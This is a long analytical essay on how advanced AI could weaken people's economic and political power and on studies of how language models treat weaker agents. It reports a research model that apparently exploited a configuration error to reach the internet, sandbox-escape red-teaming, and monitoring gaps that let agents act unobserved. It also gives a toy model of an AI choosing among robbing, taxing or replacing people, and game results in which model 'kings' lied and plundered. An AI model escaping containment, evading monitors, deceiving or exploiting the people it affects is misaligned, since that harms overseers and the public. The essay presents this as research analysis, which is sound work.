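Barnett is optimistic about people and AI living together, but he takes the danger to wages seriously. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes his estimate that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. One of his reasons is that a large supply of AI workers could make machines, rather than labour, the scarce resource. Another is that landowners could take a growing share of income, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. AI systems may also be able to work for less than it costs to feed a person. People could still live like comfortable retirees, as he pictures, because retirees don't live on wages,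 but nearly everyone would depend on savings or government payments.

Wages might also rise before they fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shows a simplified path, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while some tasks still need people and then collapse before AI can do everything. Drago and Laine mention another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which AI never takes over the last few tasks and wages eventually recover. We couldn't tell from a few good years for workers which path we were on.

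Comparative advantage offers even less protection against seizure, because it only implies that both sides can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone. Suppose an AI gains $10 a day by trading with someone, but could gain $30 a day from the land and electricity she uses. The AI does better by trading with her than by ignoring her, but better still by taking her land and electricity, unless the law or some concern for her stops it. It might also get them legally. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people struggle to afford necessities while total output keeps growing.

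### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in the early 1980s that the role of human workers would shrink, just as the role of farm horses had shrunk after tractors arrived. Horse numbers had at first grown alongside new technology, rising about sixfold in the United States between 1840 and 1900. Railways took over long journeys, but people still needed horses to haul goods to and from the stations. Tractors, trucks and cars then took over that work too, and the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

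A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but on most farms its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Farmers later used nearly all of that land for other things.

The comparison fails in one important way, because horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. People own nearly all of the world's land and companies, and those who own property can live on the income from it even if their work pays little. In many countries, people also elect the government. They decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas horse numbers fell largely because their owners stopped breeding them. Low wages therefore needn't cause the human population to collapse.

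But the poorer half of American households hold only 2% to 3% of the country's wealth, so they would need government payments. Drago and Laine point out that rich countries would find it hard to extend such payments to foreigners under anything like today's politics. A poor country without a large AI company might have little to tax. Property and votes protect people only if someone strong enough enforces their rights, as the removal of the Cherokee showed.

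### Taxing people or replacing them

In Thompson's model, a monopolist AI can trade with people, tax them or steal from them, but it can't build machines to do their work. The extension below adds that choice. It does not come from Thompson or any published study, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose taxing people brings in 40 a year. Replacing them costs 200 once and brings in 60 a year, beginning immediately. If the AI's patience is δ, taxing forever is worth 40/(1 − δ) and replacing people is worth 60/(1 − δ) − 200. Replacing them is better when

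20/(1 − δ) > 200

which means that δ must be above 0.9. The table also includes stealing, which brings in 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, as in the earlier example.

| Patience (δ) | Stealing | Taxing | Replacing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −80 | Stealing |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 100 | Taxing |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 400 | Taxing or replacing |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 1,000 | Replacing |

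In the extended model, an AI prefers taxing people only if its patience is between about 0.67 and 0.9. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one replaces them. Greater patience can therefore remove people's protection, whereas Thompson treats a superintelligence's patience as good for them.

Cheaper machines narrow the range of patience (δ) in which taxing people is the AI's best choice. If replacing people costs K and brings in R a year, while taxing them brings in T, replacement is better than taxing when δ is above 1 − (R − T)/K. This threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when K falls from 200 to 100, and to 0.6 when K falls to 50. Taxing is then never the best choice, because the AI prefers stealing to taxing whenever δ is below 0.67.

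The extension assumes that people and machines compete for the same land or energy. If there were enough for both, the AI could collect 40 a year from people and 60 from its machines. It might also keep people as a backup if it wasn't sure the machines would go on working.

Some concern for people would also help, but once people are replaceable, a more patient AI has to care about them more before it will leave them where they are. Suppose taxing people harms them by 40 a year and replacing them harms them by 100, because they lose the land they live on. With δ at 0.95, an AI keeps taxing them if it gives this harm a care weight above about 0.17. With δ at 0.99, the weight must be above 0.3, and the minimum approaches one third as δ approaches 1.

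Thompson considers an AI that is already self-sufficient and writes that it would have "little reason to steal". That is plausible for zinc, which the AI could mine itself, but not for the land under people's houses. He doesn't consider when an AI that still depends on people would choose to stop depending on them.

### States and companies that no longer need people

People could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. American households account for about 70% of the country's spending, and for over a century workers have received around 60% of its income. Companies have therefore had to pay people and make things that people want. If AI does the work, more of the income will go to whoever controls the AI, and companies will increasingly make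 what those buyers want. A manager who insists on keeping people in charge may lose business to one who doesn't.

Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens, since they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms too many of their relatives risks a coup. Fear of revolution also helped to extend the vote in nineteenth-century Europe. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with AI would need its citizens less and have less reason to fear them.

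In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, they can't meet their basic needs. Government payments could prevent the worse version for a while, but people who live on those payments need the state far more than it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track warning signs such as AI's share of national income, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

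Drago and Laine make much the same argument by comparing AI with oil. A government that gets its money from oil has little reason to build schools, because its income doesn't depend on skilled workers. Economists call the poor results in many such countries the resource curse, and Drago and Laine expect AI to produce a similar "intelligence curse". They think it will be worse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

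But oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

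Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their survival. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 in the middle of a communist-led rebellion, and public services could help him win people over. If that is right, Omanis did well because their ruler feared them, even though he didn't need their taxes. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because AI police and soldiers could remove a ruler's fear of the people as well.

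Norway did even better without a rebellion. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and a study that Drago and Laine cite found that countries with strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. Countries with good institutions might therefore share the income from AI fairly if they set up the rules before most people lose their jobs. But Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still depends on human taxpayers, police and soldiers, so its example doesn't show that a democracy would last if it needed none of them.

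Political scientists also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Poor countries with weak governments may depend on oil because they have developed little else, in which case the oil isn't the main cause of their problems.

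Drago and Laine also overstate their case when they claim that powerful actors care about ordinary people only because people bring in money or can affect who holds power. British voters paid more for sugar for years to hurt the slave trade, although Africans could neither bring them money nor affect who held power in Britain. Drago and Laine also list moral change since the Enlightenment among the reasons states began to treat people better. They need only the weaker claim that self-interest was an important reason for this better treatment and may disappear.

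*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because millions of people who had just lost their jobs would still have votes and might use them to slow AI down or tax it heavily. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI companies will use their growing wealth to influence those voters, and that any country that slows down risks falling behind its rivals. Either side could be right, and much depends on whether voters act before governments can manage without them.

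Drago and Laine think governments and engineers can still avoid the curse. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give each person AI systems that serve that person's interests. The first idea works only while a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. The second could last longer, because someone who controls a useful AI has something to sell even if her own work is worth nothing.

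### What people could still stop in late 2026

AI developers can still punish their systems' misbehaviour, at least in the sense of stopping it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had also stopped using these models internally.

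A sanction is useful only if someone notices the offence. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route out that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But in October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. So p in the choice rule was well above zero for these systems, but keeping it there took constant work.

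AI systems also still needed people, though less than before. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a filing for its planned share sale, the company said Claude had written more than 90% of the code contributed in September (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Both figures are Anthropic's own and may appeal to investors.

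ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside group, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had also concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's conclusions harder for others to check.

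Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A person can refuse at each wait, but the delays also give the company a reason to let the agents continue without asking.

Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first stop hiring junior staff and only later dismiss people, working upwards. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that the share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, although the company hired more technical staff overall. About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in an April survey that they were hiring less because of AI. These findings fit the first stage of the prediction, but Anthropic tripled in size in a year and makes the technology, so other companies may not follow.

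As AI does more of a company's work, stopping it would disrupt the company more. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. This figure doesn't measure the cost of a pause, but it suggests that switching Claude off would disrupt most of the company. Like the people in Thompson's first model who tolerate theft, a company that can't work without its AI may put up with incidents that would once have made it switch the AI off. A government could still order the company to switch it off, but would be reluctant to if the same AI ran its tax office and army.

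## How people and AI systems treat each other now

If an AI no longer needs people and they can no longer switch it off, their safety depends on its values. Nobody can observe an AI in that position yet, but researchers can observe how today's language models treat beings that have no power over them. Animals are the obvious group to study first.

### What language models say about animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 short statements about using animals, such as a speaker's praise for a new pigskin jacket. The models judged whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average they labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They labelled statements about fur wrong more often than statements about meat (49% against 28%), much as people in Western countries condemn fur more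 than meat. More capable models weren't consistently more critical.

The 86% and 34% figures can be consistent, because someone who sees nothing wrong with eating pork can still agree that it means treating pigs worse than people. The answers suggest that the models learned ordinary opinions about animals from their training text.

The team also gave seven models the sinking-boat dilemmas that Wilks and colleagues had put to children and adults. The models almost always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, an even stronger preference than the adults had shown. Another set of dilemmas suggests that the models didn't prefer humans simply for being human. In these, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease, and there is medicine for only one. The researchers varied how mentally capable each was but told the models that both could suffer equally.

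| Who is more capable? | Whom the seven models favoured | Whom people favoured in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody | The human |
| The chimpanzee | The chimpanzee (five models) or nobody (two) | The human |
| The human | The human (six models) | The human |

When the choice was between two humans, nearly all the models favoured the more capable one. People leaned that way only slightly.

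Ranking lives by mental capacity puts humans above chimpanzees and would put a superintelligence above humans. If an AI weighs harm in proportion to capacity and is ten times as capable as a person, its care weight for that person is 0.1. That equals the threshold in the starting case of the choice rule, where people can still punish the AI and trade with it, but is far below the 0.5 needed when they can do neither. If the AI is a hundred times as capable, the weight falls to 0.01. Such an AI could treat people terribly without being prejudiced in favour of machines. People would be safer with an AI that favoured humans whatever their abilities, even though it would be more speciesist.

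The study doesn't show that any model would go that far. A doctor with one dose of medicine might give it to the more capable patient and still never kill the other for his organs. In the study's dilemmas, the two patients differed only in species and capacity, and the descriptions drew attention to capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have responded the same way to some irrelevant feature. The psychological tests were probably in the models' training data, all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the dilemmas involved an AI.

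Newer models seem to mention animals more often. In informal tests for Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), GPT-5.1 listed animal welfare among the world's ten most pressing ethical issues in six out of ten attempts. But chatbots still supplied recipes for any meat except cat and dog.

### What they do when sparing an animal has a price

Tests like these can't show whether a model acts on its answers, as *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) therefore had nine models drive tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 extra units from a tank of about 200. No tractor ran out of fuel. The models avoided nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood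 the trade-offs.

In one version, the researchers told each crew that its score would depend partly on its morality, but did not define the word. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals, and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. Five of the six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, killed fewer than 6%. When the researchers removed all mention of morality, all six killed more than 84%.

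The animals had no power in either version, and the models gave up just as much to spare them. The models changed their behaviour because of what people had told them, so the animals' safety depended on the person writing the instructions. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked weakened even that protection. Claude Sonnet 5 then killed 18% of the animals instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% instead of 4%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text made no difference.

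Every model also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues interpret as concern for the farmer's property. In the speciesism study, by contrast, farm animals got less protection. Models usually complied with a prompt about killing pigs or cows but refused when it was about dogs or dolphins. In both studies, though, the models seem to have followed human interests or customs more than any steady concern for animals. That may be good enough in an AI that obeys decent people, but it is not reassuring about an AI that has stopped taking instructions.

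The models may have treated the simulated farm as a game, so their behavior may not show how they would treat real pigs. People who run over pedestrians in a video game don't usually do it on the road. The models were instructed to act as though the farm were real, but we can't tell whether they did.

### Kings and peasants

Models tend to be generous in the bargaining games that researchers use with people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review, finds them mostly fairer or more cooperative than humans. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models playing the dictator game often had a strong preference for fairness, although their standing instructions changed the results significantly. Because the recipient in that game is powerless, these results might be evidence that models don't exploit the weak, but the evidence is limited because the games are famous and a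 model's training text probably says many times that an equal split is the decent choice.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) used a longer game in which four copies of the same model share a pool of $120. In each of 12 rounds, each player can take up to $30. Taking $3 earns that player $1, while leaving it in the pool earns each of the four players 75 cents. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

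In the first version, the players are equals and choose at the same time. In the second, one player is a boss who chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, the last player is a king who can take everything left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
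|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The boss results are the most surprising, because a boss can take no more than an equal. Moving last, or being called a boss, was enough to ruin the pool in many runs. Bosses took more than their sustainable share far more often than workers did, so workers weren't the main cause.

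The kings' behaviour counts against Thompson's argument that a patient ruler will look after what it can tax. Four equal copies of GPT-4o-mini earned $1,032 in total, or $258 each. When one was king, all four together earned $42, so the king ended up much poorer than an equal. In a separate test, the models picked the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the plunder. GPT-5 preserved the pool as a boss but destroyed it within about four rounds as a king, so a more capable AI won't necessarily follow its own interests better.

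GPT-4o had the same power as the other kings but left enough in the pool for it to survive. So did Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of five further models that Borah tested. The treatment of animals follows the same pattern, with equal power leading to very different treatment. How a model uses its power seems to depend partly on something about the model itself, whether we call it values or habits from training.

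The chance to lie may have changed the kings' motives as well as their tactics. Human readers classified 90% of GPT-4o's written reasoning as concerned with others when it played an ordinary king, but only 50% when it could deceive the peasants. However, a model's written reasoning isn't always a true account of why it acts, and the readers judged only ten samples for each model in each role and game.

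Borah took the design from an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which giving one person such powers also damaged cooperation. The smaller models took three or four times as much as the human kings did. But Borah ran each game only five times, the other players could not punish the king or talk to it, and every king played with copies of itself. The results might be different if the peasants were people.

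### Bargaining with a weaker model

A stronger party can also gain at a weaker one's expense without using force. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

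*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar advantage in simulated bargaining between firms. GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the weaker GPT-5-mini whether it was buying or selling, largely because it was willing to hold out longer. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one didn't always get the larger share.

Neither experiment shows that the stronger model cared less about the weaker side. Opus and Haiku both negotiated for a good price for their employees, and Opus was better at it. But the results show a problem with the view that exchange protects the weak. Both sides agreed to every deal, yet the gap in ability still affected how they split the gains. A person who doesn't notice a bad deal has no reason to complain or look for another trading partner, so sanctions and the option to leave don't protect her.

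### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose to put a capable AI in charge of simpler agents and watch what it does. They call this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd protects his flock but also kills some of it. The AI gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of four measures: how far it uses the simpler agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much it looks after them when it gains nothing, and how highly it prioritises its own survival. It must also be able to justify its behaviour.

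In one example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs recharging. Nobody tells the household robot how to treat the others, and its reward depends only on how well the household runs.

The test measures whether an AI treats weaker agents as people treat animals, which Bouneffouf and colleagues consider a potentially dangerous threshold. An AI passes if it scores well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, and its score for care falls between two limits. An AI that looked after weaker agents devotedly and never exploited them would therefore fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, but the scoring does not guarantee this.

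Even with a better pass mark, the test's results could be misleading. The main robot might free the cleaning robot only because it is rewarded for a clean floor. It might also behave well because people are watching and could switch it off. Neglecting a toy that feels nothing is not a sign of cruelty. A good justification also proves little, since people who eat meat can usually justify doing so.

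A more useful version would make the simpler agents useless to the AI, then compare how it treats them when it believes someone is watching and when it believes nobody is. It is hard to convince a capable AI that nobody is watching, because it may suspect a test whatever the researchers do. HarvestBench partly addressed this by leaving animals off the list of things that counted towards the score, to hide from the models what the researchers were measuring.

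Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that even when nobody could punish it, an AI might treat weaker beings as it hopes its own, more powerful successor will treat it. This resembles Barnett's argument that AI systems will protect the obsolete because they expect to become obsolete themselves. Van Belle is highly confident in the principle but admits that no empirical evidence supports it. The principle would work only if the successor knew how the older AI had behaved and chose to reciprocate, and a successor with different values might do neither.

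### How people treat AI systems

For now, people are the stronger party. A company can retrain, copy or delete a model without the model's agreement. Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests, so it is unclear whether this harms the model. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current systems matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain".

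Some American states have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 to 2, and Tennessee's legislature passed one by 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would deny personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, bodies of water and the weather.

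Most of these lawmakers seem worried about companies rather than machines. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop the makers of self-driving cars from blaming crashes on the software. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that legal experts share the concern that companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility.

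Denying AI systems legal personhood needn't lead to cruelty, since cruelty laws already protect dogs, which aren't legal persons. Nor does personhood depend on being able to suffer, as companies have it and nobody thinks they feel pain. But a second Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, goes further and would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law, which would make even a cruelty law hard to justify. An Ohio proposal also goes further and would stop AI systems from owning property or managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. That would rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein think would make people safer. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical. A later legislature could repeal them, but only if enough of its members cared about AI systems or wanted something from them.

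The public is less certain than the lawmakers. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people routinely excluded AI systems from the beings they felt moral concern for, yet expressed some concern for the systems' welfare and rights. They were more concerned when an AI seemed human-like, helpful, independent or able to have experiences. Fox News also cites a survey by the marketing firm Fractl in which 16% of users said they had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient.

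### Whether it helps that AI systems can talk

Barnett argued that people exploit animals largely because animals can't communicate well enough to negotiate. AI systems can, so they might seem to be a good test of his claim.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found experimental support for it in *Playing Against the Machine*. They note that in earlier studies, people who couldn't communicate with an AI partner expected it to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Their own experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if neither did, each got 17. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

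Participants who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. Participants who chatted with the AI before every round cooperated at least as much as those who did the same with a human partner.

But this AI could retaliate, unlike a farm animal. It usually copied the participant's previous move, and once someone had cheated it, it withheld cooperation for longer than people did. A game lasted five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earned about 150 points. Cheating in the first round against a partner who never cooperated again earned about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Talking seems to have helped people settle on an arrangement that earned them more points. The experiment didn't test whether talking would make them kinder to an AI that couldn't retaliate.

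Outside the laboratory, AI systems speak fluently but still have almost no say in what happens to them. Barnett could reply, as he did about slavery, that language alone doesn't guarantee a bargain. A bigger difficulty is that we can't assume what a model says about itself is true. One of the agents in Project Deal apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks it was playing the part of a human writing online. Another agent's employee let it choose a present for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls, which the company keeps in the office on its behalf. Since a model can make up a move to a new home, its claim to want ping-pong balls, or not to want to be switched off, is weak evidence that it wants anything.

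People also decide what these systems may say. New York passed a law in October 2026 that bars chatbots from telling minors anything that could make them believe the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The law is meant to protect children and may well do so, but what a chatbot tells a child about its feelings will now depend on the law, whether or not the chatbot has any.

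A pig's nerves and behaviour are good evidence that it feels pain, even though it can't describe it. A chatbot's description of pain, however detailed, is very weak evidence that the chatbot feels any. If people's concern depends on fluent speech, they may come to care more about chatbots than about pigs, although the case for protecting pigs is much stronger.

The way people treat AI systems today is also poor evidence for choosing between the three explanations, because all three predict it. People have nearly all the power, they gain a great deal from using the systems, and most of them don't believe the systems can be harmed. In the choice rule, H may be zero. Suppose there is a 5% chance that using a system in some way does it a harm of 200. The expected harm is 10, so even a person who gave it the same weight as her own losses would give up at most 10 to prevent it. That might justify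 a small precaution, but hardly anyone would stop using the system. We would learn more about people's values from how they treated an AI they were sure could suffer.
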